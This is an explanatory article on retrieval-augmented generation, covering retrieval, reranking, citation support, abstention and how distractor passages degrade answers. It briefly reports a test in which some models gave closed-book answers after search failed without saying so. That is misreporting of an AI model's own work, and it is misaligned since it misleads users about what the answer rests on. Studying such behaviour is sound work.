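# Retrieval-augmented generation and the verification bottleneck

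## How a retrieval system gets from many documents to one answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. Without the documents, the model gives a closed-book answer, based only on its training, which ends at some date and contains nothing from a company's private files. Companies use RAG for chatbots that answer from manuals, contracts or case law, and chatbots that search the web work on the same principle. Many of these products also attach citations, so a reader can go from a sentence in the answer to the page it cites.

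Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each, used a search component to pick a handful for each question, and trained that component together with a model that wrote the answers. Their reasons still hold. Knowledge inside a model is hard to update and inspect, whereas anyone can replace or read the documents in an index. Many later systems skip the joint training and paste the search results into the input of a model that has already been trained.

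Suppose someone asks a RAG system what year the lighthouse at Estby, a fictional harbour town, became automatic. The correct year, 1987, is in the harbour authority's annual report. But the editor of a tourist website once swapped two digits and printed 1978, and the editors of about thirty other sites copied the mistake. The system's index contains all these pages, among a great many others.

### From a million passages to a thousand candidates

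Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts every document into passages, usually of a few hundred words each. Engineers measure passages in tokens, the units of text that a model processes, which average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours. It documents a search tool that the company scheduled for closure in August 2026, but *Vector Stores*, OpenAI's reference page for its document stores, gives the same default. The overlap keeps context for sentences near a cut. It also puts most paragraphs into the index twice, so two search results may contain the same paragraph from the same source. The overlap is too short to connect a claim on page 2 with its retraction on page 9.

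The Estby index holds 1 million passages after this step. The retriever, which ranks passages by how well they match a question, then has two ways to find the 1,000 best candidates.

Keyword matching is the older method. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a passage points for every word it shares with the question. Rare words add more points than common ones, and the formula discounts repetition and length. Here, "Estby" adds many points and "year" almost none. A passage about the day the last keeper went home scores badly if it lacks the word "automatic".

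Embeddings are meant to close that gap. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, a vector, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar vectors. The retriever then measures the angle between the question's vector *q* and the passage's vector *d*, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

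The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With only two numbers per text, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while the same question and a passage at (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real vectors contain more numbers; OpenAI's tool used 256. Because the system computes the passage vectors in advance, a new question requires only one embedding and a quick comparison.

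The cosine score reflects whether two texts share a subject more than whether they assert the same thing. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) took documents that support a given claim and had a language model rewrite the supporting sentence into its opposite, leaving the rest alone. For example, a sentence about a child's white blood cell count returning to normal became one about the count often staying high. Where the edit changed less than 2% of the text, two current embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. BM25 scored it higher in 84%. Keyword matching doesn't measure truth either, so BM25 probably did better because the edits removed words that the original shared with the question. The embedding figures may also slightly understate the models' performance, because some edits may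 not have removed the support for the claim. Of two people who audited a sample of the edits, one agreed in 88% of cases that the new version no longer supported the claim, the other in only 58%.

Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the two lists. The usual formula, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the search scores and gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears on. A passage in third place on one list and tenth on the other gets 1/63 + 1/70, about 0.030. That puts it above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which gets 1/61, about 0.016. Appearing on both lists is evidence only that a passage fits the question. The Estby pages with 1978 and those with 1987 share a subject and nearly all their words, and both are among the 1,000 candidates.

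### From a thousand candidates to ten

An embedding model has to turn a passage into numbers before the question is asked. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can take into account how their words relate. Some rerankers, known as cross-encoders, score each question-passage pair. Others are general language models that take a numbered batch of passages and return the passage numbers in order of relevance.

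The difference shows up clearly with negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reran and extended a test in which each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two questions, one for each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so guessing yields 25%. The best embedding model scored 39%, the best cross-encoder 65%, and OpenAI's o3-mini, used as a reranker, 77%. People score 100%. A simple keyword method scored 2%, presumably because it ranked the same document first for both questions, which is a second reason to be cautious about BM25's good results on the edited documents. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may well do better, but a reranker still has to process every question-document pair afresh, so designers put it at the end and use it only on a short list.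 In the Estby system, it reorders the best 100 candidates, and the top 10 go forward.

A reranker judges relevance, which has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has held a competition for RAG systems since 2024. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a baseline much like the Estby system. The baseline runs two searches that fetch 1,000 passages each, then merges and reranks the results and keeps 100. Assessors graded passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the question they covered. For a question about sport and society, one passage came from a website that sells essay-writing services to students, and the text still included the advertisement. It received a 2, "Relevant",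 which was correct under the rules because the passage covered the societal impact of sport. The scale does not measure who wrote a page or whether its contents are true.

### Writing the answer and attaching citations

The system puts the ten passages, the question and some instructions into the context window, which holds all the tokens a model can take in at once. OpenAI's tool stopped at 20 passages or 16,000 tokens (roughly 12,000 words) for most models, out of a store that could hold 100 million files.

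The order and mix of the passages matter in a different way when a language model reads them. Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that the usual measures of a good ranking assume a person who starts at the top and skips what is useless. A language model takes in the whole list, so a distractor (a passage that looks relevant but does not contain the answer) can make the model's answer worse, whereas a person would have skipped it.

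The answering model, the language model that reads the passages and writes the answer, then produces its text token by token. No rule fixes how it should weigh one passage against another, or the passages against what it learned in training. Suppose seven of the ten Estby passages give 1978, one from the harbour authority's report gives 1987, and two describe the tower's architecture. A model that follows the majority will write 1978. The seven passages seem to confirm one another, but they all repeat the same typing error, and no step so far has tested whether they are independent.

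*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) compares two ways of adding citations. The model can write them along with the sentences, or the system can draft the answer first and look for suitable passages afterwards. Either way, the citation step tries to match a sentence with a passage. The Estby system returns one sentence that gives 1978 as the year of automation, with seven citations, and another that describes the tower, with an eighth. The reader opens the first link, finds 1978 there too, and closes the tab.

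### Four questions about a cited answer

That reader has checked something, but not the date. A supported claim is one that the cited page states or implies, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is a matter of whether the answer is true, and evaluators judge it against a reference answer or ask experts, whatever the answer cites. The two come apart in both directions:

| Year in the answer | Cited page | Accurate? | Supported? |
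|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Tourist website with the date 1978 | No | Yes |
| 1987 | Page on the tower's architecture, without a date | Yes | No |
| 1987 | Harbour authority's report with the date 1987 | Yes | Yes |
| 1978 | Harbour authority's report with the date 1987 | No | No |

Support is the easier of the two to test, because the checker needs only the sentence and the page it cites. The TREC competition grades each sentence as having full, partial or no support. A sentence without a citation automatically gets "no support", even if it is true.

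A model can cite a page that supports its answer without having used that page. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the page supports the statement and also helped cause the model to produce it. In the paper's example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree. The result looks exactly the same as if the model had taken the answer from the passage.

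Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a small open model for this. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues, who devised the test, had found rates of up to 57%, but they counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, a filter that Khan and Bhuyan reject. One objection to both versions is that the altered passage did contain part of the answer. The experiment shows that a few matching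 words can change which passage the model cites, but it does not prove that the model ignored the Ledger passage the first time.

The last consideration is whether the page itself is reliable. For NIST's *2019 Decision (Health Misinformation) Track* (2020), assessors read web pages about medical treatments and recorded separately whether each page was relevant, whether it presented the treatment as effective, and whether it was credible. Comparing the page's position with accepted medical opinion then gave a measure of correctness. So people can make these judgements separately, but someone has to read every page.

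A ranking formula can use such judgements once they exist. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiplied each document's similarity score by a weight for its source type, and the precision of the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. But their collection had only 120 health documents, and the low-credibility sources were recognisable from their labels. On the open web, someone would first have to assign the labels, and might well give a town's tourist office the same one as its harbour authority.

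### The verification bottleneck

The verification bottleneck is the gap between the number of sources a system can retrieve and the number that a model or a person can read, compare and judge for reliability. Comparing a million passages with one opened page overstates the gap, because nearly all of the million are about something else. A fairer count includes only the passages that bear on the date. Suppose the Estby index contains forty of these: thirty-odd copies of the error, the annual report, and a few newspaper articles from 1987.

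Current context windows can easily hold all forty passages, but longer inputs cost more, so designers often include only ten or twenty. The system selects these by relevance, and a copy of the error is as relevant as a newspaper article from the time. If the cutoff is ten and the newspaper articles rank eleventh and twelfth, the model never receives them.

Cross-checking every passage against every other quickly becomes slow, because *n* passages form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which means 45 comparisons for ten passages, 780 for forty and 499,500 for a thousand. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), the paper that made sentence embeddings practical, reported that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with a model that processed both sentences of each pair together, and about 5 seconds with embeddings. Faster chips have since reduced the time but not the number of pairs. Embeddings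 are good at finding texts on the same subject but poor at telling agreement from contradiction. They can therefore narrow down which pairs are worth comparing, but a slower model still has to compare them.

Even a complete comparison would not settle the Estby date, because most of the pages give the wrong one. Someone would have to discover that thirty pages share one origin. The organisers of the TREC collection removed near-duplicates by comparing short overlapping runs of text, which left 113,520,750 passages, according to *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025). Such a filter catches pages with largely the same wording, but it would miss a travel article that repeats the tourist website's date in a new sentence.

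The tightest limit is how much a person will check. Upadhyay and colleagues report that even in the 2025 TREC competition, NIST's trained assessors judged the relevance of search results for only 22 of the 105 questions and, when checking citations, looked only at the first source for each sentence. An ordinary reader has less time than those assessors. The reader in Estby could have opened all eight links without finding the right year, because the harbour authority's report was in the model's input but was not cited.

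## Answers with and without retrieval

The Estby system got the year wrong, but a model without documents might not have done any better. Few texts mention the automation of a small harbour's lighthouse, so the model would probably have guessed or declined to answer. Testing whether retrieval helps requires asking the same model the same questions with and without the retrieved passages.

### The first results

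Lewis and colleagues could make that comparison only in part. Their answering model was BART, a network with 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and they combined passages differently from most later systems. BART processed the question with each passage separately, and the system then weighted the results by the retriever's scores:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

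Here *x* is the question, *z* is one of the *k* passages that the retriever ranked highest, and *y* is a possible answer. A passage that the retriever gave a probability of 0.6 had three times the influence of one given 0.2. An answer that appeared in several passages gained probability from each, so here too, thirty copies of one error would have made that error more probable.

"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" tested its system on four sets of short factual questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched a reference answer. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system scored 44.5%. The best closed-book model, which answered without retrieval, was an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 with extra training, and it scored 36.6%. The lead was similar on TriviaQA (68.0% against 60.5%) but under one point on WebQuestions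 (45.5% against 44.7%). The paper gives no closed-book score for the fourth set.

These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone, but the system with the much smaller answering model still came out ahead. Retrieval also helped in the tests where Lewis and colleagues ran BART itself without passages. On a task of judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 72.5%. People who compared 452 pairs of quiz clues judged the RAG system's clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and BART's in 7.1%. The RAG system also drew on its training. In the Natural Questions cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer, it got 11.8% right.

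### Rare facts

The advantage of retrieval depends heavily on how often people write about the subject. To measure this, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions. They turned facts from the Wikidata database into questions, such as who directed a given film, and used each subject's monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how widely people discuss it.

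Without passages, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered about 35% of the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, it got 19% right, while GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 6 billion parameters, got about 15%. Nearly all the benefit of size was on questions about popular subjects. When given a single Wikipedia passage per question, a GPT-Neo with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without passages on those 4,000 questions.

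A likely explanation is that a model learns a fact more reliably the more often it appears in the training text, while a search can find a fact that appears in the index only once, such as on a little-read page about an obscure film. But on popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without a retrieved passage.

### Corrected and spoiled answers

A gain in accuracy is a balance of two numbers. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents. With documents, it corrects 25 of its 40 wrong answers but spoils 5 of its 60 right ones. Its score is then 60 + 25 − 5 = 80. Mallen and colleagues published the same breakdown for GPT-3 on PopQA:

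| Outcome, per 100 questions | Worked example | GPT-3 on PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without passages | 55 | 24 |
| Corrected by retrieval | 25 | 17 |
| Spoiled by retrieval | 5 | 10 |
| Wrong with and without passages | 15 | 49 |
| Net change | +20 | +7 |

Retrieval gave GPT-3 a net gain of 7 points, but the model also got 10 answers wrong that it had right without retrieval. Most of these errors were due to failed searches. The retrieved passage contained the correct answer for only 14% of the questions that GPT-3 got wrong after retrieval, compared with 88% of those that retrieval corrected.

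The same net gain can come from very different systems. A model that corrected all 40 of its wrong answers but spoiled 20 right ones would also end up at 80. That is the same improvement as in the worked example, with four times as many right answers spoiled.

It also matters how good the model was to begin with. Let *a* be its closed-book accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects and *s* the share of right answers that it spoils. The accuracy with retrieval is then

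$$a+(1-a)\,c-a\,s$$

and retrieval stops paying off when *a* rises above *c*/(*c* + *s*). In the worked example, *c* is 25/40 and *s* is 5/60, so the break-even point is a closed-book accuracy of 88%. For GPT-3 on PopQA, *c* is 17/66 and *s* is 10/34, and the break-even point is only 47%. The formula assumes that *c* and *s* stay the same as models improve, which they probably don't, since a better model may also be better at ignoring a useless passage. But it does explain why retrieval can help on one set of questions and hurt on another with no change to the search.

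Mallen and colleagues switched retrieval off for popular subjects, setting a separate popularity threshold for each type of question. The best version, in which GPT-3 also wrote some background passages, reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above any method that treated all questions alike. A perfect rule for choosing between GPT-3's answers with and without a retrieved passage would have scored 24 + 17 + 10 = 51%.

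### Current models with search on and off

Newer models answer much more accurately without retrieval, so on well-documented subjects a search has little left to correct. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without web access, get only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact, a test of long answers. With web search, GPT-5 scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is almost no room to improve on that score.

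Fan and colleagues therefore wrote harder questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question included an instruction to cite sources. For the first three subjects, a judging model extracted up to five claims from each answer and looked for the cited sources, including the full text of PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support the claim. For programming, it checked whether the answer used packages or functions that do not exist, and failed the whole answer if it found even one.

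They ran two models with search both off and on, and the percentages below are hallucination rates, so lower is better:

| Subject | GPT-5.2, search off | GPT-5.2, search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Claude Opus 4.5, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
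| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Both models date from late 2025 and have successors. Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming, but both increases are small enough to be chance, given samples of at most 1,500 claims and 600 answers. They suggest that search did little for those combinations.

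The test measures support, though, and the accuracy of the answers may have improved by less. With search off, a model has to cite sources from memory, and a true statement with a garbled reference counts as a hallucination. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% once it could search. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2's share may have stayed high because the models often could not open the PDFs they found, and because GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude more often cited encyclopaedic pages. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing pages that were easier to read. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only 87.9% of decisions about content.

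Accuracy depends on the model even when search is available. OpenAI found that, on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled, 4.5% of the claims from GPT-5 with reasoning were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. Both results compare models, so they don't isolate the effect of search.

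The Astra card does include a test of what happens when search fails outright. OpenAI set tasks that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the final answers that did not mention the problem. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol gave such answers ten times as often as Astra. A user may mistake one of these closed-book answers for one based on a search.

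### Small models

Some developers run small models on phones or on a company's own machines to save money or keep data private. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, found that retrieval often made small models' answers worse, even though they store fewer facts and so would seem well suited to it.

The main experiment used four models with between 360 million and 7 billion parameters. Pandey first asked each model every question without passages and sorted the questions by whether it got them right. Each model then answered again, once with the results of an ordinary embedding search and once with a passage containing the answer placed at the top. The smallest model had got only 11 questions right without passages, too few to draw conclusions from. With passages, the other three gave wrong answers to between 42% and 64% of the questions they had previously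 got right, depending on the model and the type of search. Even when given a passage containing the answer, they corrected only 10.0% to 14.6% of their wrong answers.

For the largest of the four, the balance comes out like this. It answered 18.5% of the questions correctly on its own. With ordinary search, it lost 51.2% of those and corrected 8.0% of the rest:

$$0.815\times 8.0-0.185\times 51.2\approx -3.0\ \text{points}$$

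When the passage was guaranteed to contain the answer, the corresponding rates were 41.6% and 14.6%, and the net effect became a gain of 4.2 points. Telling a model that it could ignore the passages made almost no difference. In a smaller trial with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 19.5% without passages, 12.0% when the model was told to use them and 12.5% when it was told it could rely on its own knowledge.

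These figures probably overstate the harm. Pandey required an exact match with the reference answer. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, one model answered that, according to the context, construction ran from 1887 to 1889, and it got no credit because the reference was just "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. Passages probably encourage this kind of wordy reply, so some of the "lost" answers may have been right. Pandey also chose the guaranteed passages by searching for the text of the answer. A passage can contain the word "Denmark" without giving the location of the Jutland Peninsula, and the right response is then to say that the passage doesn't answer the question. Refusals made up 24% of the largest model's failures with these passages.

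The ordinary search was also weak. Its index covered about 2% of English Wikipedia, and the top five passages included the answer for only 28.2% of the Natural Questions items and 20.8% of those from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Pandey had planned to include PopQA, but the search found no answers to its questions. The study therefore left out the rare subjects on which Mallen and colleagues had seen the largest gains.

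Results from a better-stocked index show that a small model can gain a lot from retrieval. In *Sufficient Context*, a study carried out largely at Google, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model five Wikipedia passages per question and had a language model judge whether its answers meant the same as the reference. With passages, the share of correct answers rose from 32% to 46.6% on HotpotQA and from 6.6% to 28.8% on Musique, which has even longer chains of facts and comes with its own passages. Pandey's finding that small models often write something unrelated to the passage is harder to dismiss, since such answers account for 61% of the largest model's failures. An uncompressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model also did worse with passages (17.5%) than without (24.0%), so Pandey's compression of the other models cannot be the whole cause. But that test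 used the same thin index and strict scoring.

### When the passages do not settle the question

A search can also return passages that are on the right subject but don't contain enough information to answer the question. It is then often best for the model to decline to answer, or abstain. Joren and colleagues wanted to know how often models do this. They first defined passages as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from them. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York is insufficient for a question about Bob's birthplace. Passages that contradict each other are also insufficient if there is no way to tell which is right.

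The definition does not require the answer to be true. If all ten Estby passages gave 1978, they would be sufficient. This is deliberate, because a working system has no reference answer and must judge the passages as they are.

On 115 difficult questions that people had labelled by hand, 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not. The results, in per cent, for the three strongest models:

| Model | Passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
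|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Insufficient | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4o | Insufficient | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Insufficient | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |

When Gemini answered from insufficient passages, it was wrong about four times in five, and GPT-4o was wrong about two times in five. Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude are all 2024 models and the samples are small, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products. The table is more useful for separating wrong answers from abstentions, which an accuracy score does not do. With insufficient passages, Gemini, Claude and the smaller Gemma 27B were each right 9.6% of the time, but a model that abstained on all the other questions would have the same score.

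Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less when they have passages. Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, Claude's from 84.1% to 52% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of the drop is an intended effect of retrieval. Gemini had declined every question in FreshQA, a set whose answers change over time, and with current web pages it could answer many of them. But some of the abstentions turned into wrong answers. The researchers suspect that having any passages makes a model more confident, though they did not test that explanation.

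A system that abstained whenever the passages were insufficient would lose many correct answers, because on three larger question sets the models were right in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model had a fair chance of guessing correctly, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from its training. Joren and colleagues instead combined a sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and let the system abstain below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. Training Mistral to reply "I don't know" on a fifth of its training questions was less successful, as its abstention rate on Musique fell from 11.8% to about 2%.

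Whether a correct answer from insufficient passages counts as a success depends on what the system is for. In *ERA*, Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026) sort questions by whether the model can answer from training and whether the passages contain the answer. If either source has the answer, they want the model to give it, ignoring the passages if they are useless. If neither has it, they train the model to abstain and treat even a correct answer as a mistake, because it could only be a lucky guess. A benchmark that scores only accuracy would reward that guess, but penalizing it makes sense for a medical chatbot, for example, because users would act just as readily on the next guess, which could be wrong.

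It is hard to build an automated judge of sufficiency that works on new material. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) describe a checker that compares an answer with each passage, then looks for missing links and conflicts across the whole set. On examples they built from HotpotQA, it scored 0.91 out of 1, and GPT-4o scored 0.73. By answering only the 30% of questions with the highest scores, the system reduced the share of unsupported answers from 26% to 16%. On a different collection of model errors, however, GPT-4o was far better at spotting unsafe answers, scoring 0.74 to the checker's 0.33.

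A system can also search again when the first results fall short. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes one that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. If someone asks for the specifications of a project's server, the project documents may contain only the server's ID, so the system has to search again using that ID. A second search could also help in the Estby example, where the 1987 newspaper articles ranked too low to be retrieved the first time. But if the first ten passages all gave 1978, a system that checked only whether it had enough context would have no reason to search again.

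## What happens when more passages are added

If the Estby system kept twelve passages instead of ten, the two newspaper articles from 1987 would reach the answering model without a second search. But each extra passage gives the model more text from which it can take a wrong answer, so designers have to balance that risk against the risk of leaving out a passage the model needs.

A study of questions about combustion science, *A unified foundational framework for knowledge injection and evaluation* (2026), allows a rough comparison of the accuracy lost to failed searches and to interference from other passages. The search found the source passage for 43.7% of the questions. Accuracy was about 70% on those and about 50% on the rest, against a theoretical ceiling of about 87%. Failed searches therefore lowered overall accuracy by about 0.563 × 37 ≈ 21 points. The shortfall after successful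 searches, which the study attributes to the other passages in the input, lowered it by about 0.437 × 17 ≈ 7 points. The 21 points may be too high, since questions whose source passages are hard to find may also be harder to answer. Even so, a system that misses the right passage more than half the time would probably benefit from more passages, even if they caused some interference.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect interference to grow with the number of distractors. Language models use a mechanism called attention, which scores every part of the input and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A distractor with a high enough score takes up the share that the passage with the answer needs. The highest score among many distractors is likely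 to be higher than the highest among few, just as the tallest of forty people is usually taller than the tallest of ten. In simplified notation, accuracy with *N* distractors is at most

$$A_N\le a_0+(1-a_0)\,p^{N}$$

Here *p* is the probability that any one distractor scores too low to interfere, and *a*₀ is the highest accuracy possible when the answer passage gets too little attention. If *p* is 0.99 and *a*₀ is 0.2, accuracy is at most 92% with 10 distractors, 74% with 40 and 49% with 100.

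The formula treats all distractors as independent and equally strong. In a ranked list, the fortieth passage is usually a weaker distractor than the second, so accuracy should fall more slowly than the formula predicts. Ghaffari and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a fact that was hidden, with several decoys in the same wording, among sentences from a novel. It answered correctly in 10 out of 10 trials with 100 sentences, and in 8 out of 10 at each of 300, 500 and 1,000 sentences. Every wrong answer came from a decoy, as the theory predicts, but accuracy did not keep falling. Ten trials per length are too few to establish how accuracy changes with length.

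### Where the answer is in the input

The best-known experiment on added passages, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), also tested their order. The researchers took 2,655 questions from Natural Questions and built inputs of 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, each at most 100 tokens long. Exactly one passage in each input contained the answer. The others were those that a retriever ranked highest among the passages without it. The researchers moved the answer passage to different positions and counted a response as correct if it contained a reference answer.

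The results, in per cent, for the long-input versions of two models:

| Passages | Model | Answer first | Lowest score in between | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.9 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| 20 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| 30 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.4 | 50.5 | 63.7 |
| 10 | Claude-1.3 | 63.1 | 58.3 | 59.7 |
| 20 | Claude-1.3 | 59.8 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| 30 | Claude-1.3 | 59.1 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

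The scores form a U when plotted against the answer's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored almost 22 points lower when the answer was in the tenth passage than when it was in the first, which put it below its closed-book score of 56.0%. Position changed Claude-1.3's score by only about 4 points. Adding 19 distractors lowered it more, from 76.4% with the answer passage alone to about 60%, even with the answer in the best position.

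These models process text in order, so a question at the end cannot affect how they process the passages before it. Liu and colleagues put the question both before and after the passages, but this barely changed the curve. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages raised every model's accuracy, but accuracy still dipped for answers in the middle.

Later results are mixed. *HELMET* (2024) extended the test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end. In long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the beginning. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with the answer in 11 positions, and found no notable difference between positions. But its task was easier in one respect, because the models had to find a single sentence surrounded by text that did not answer the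 question. On the original kind of task, Alibaba's Qwen3 models still showed the U-shape in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026). Artificially increasing the models' attention to roughly the fifth to twenty-fifth passages flattened the curve.

Researchers also disagree about whether the dip is avoidable. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the structure of the network and calls it inevitable, but its measurements come from the first 100 training steps of a very small model. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that the dip largely disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions whose answers could be anywhere in a long input. The 2026 paper itself leaves open whether such training can eliminate the dip.

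Some 2026 models have a more serious weakness when the task is in the middle of the input. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Kimi K2.5 solved only 40% of maths problems when the problem was in the middle of an input of about 8,000 tokens. When the problem was repeated at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their result when it appeared only at the end. RAG systems usually put the question last, so this weakness affects them less than it affects, for example, someone who pastes an email thread, types a question under it and then adds more documents below.

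### Competition at a fixed length

Adding passages makes the input longer and adds competing material. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues at Meta tried to separate the two effects in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026). They used two small open models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and questions from SQuAD, a dataset whose answers are short spans of text in Wikipedia passages.

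The models received three kinds of input, all built from passages cut to 50 words. The first was only the excerpt with the answer. The second added 19 strong distractors, the passages that BM25 ranked highest for the question. The third replaced 15 of those with weak distractors, which were real passages from the same collection that BM25 ranked much lower. A filter removed any distractor that contained the answer. The table gives exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

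| Input | Phi-2, exact match (%) | Phi-2, F1 | Qwen2.5, exact match (%) | Qwen2.5, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer excerpt alone | 52.5 | 0.704 | 51.5 | 0.683 |
| With 19 strong distractors | 24.5 | 0.459 | 22.0 | 0.387 |
| With 4 strong and 15 weak | 30.5 | 0.516 | 26.5 | 0.455 |

When weak distractors replaced some of the strong distractors, Phi-2 regained 6 of the 28 points it had lost. The two inputs with distractors have the same number of excerpts and almost the same number of tokens, so the most likely reason for the gain is competition rather than length. The experiment does not explain the other 22 points, many of which could be due to the four remaining strong distractors or to length.

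Exact match also exaggerates the damage. Phi-2's responses still contained the right answer 70% of the time with 19 strong distractors, and 77% of the time with mostly weak ones. Many of the responses that failed exact match therefore had extra words around the right answer, like the Eiffel Tower response in Pandey's study. Qwen2.5's gain of 4.5 points in exact match could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 9.5. The share of its responses that contained the answer rose by 9 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 15.5.

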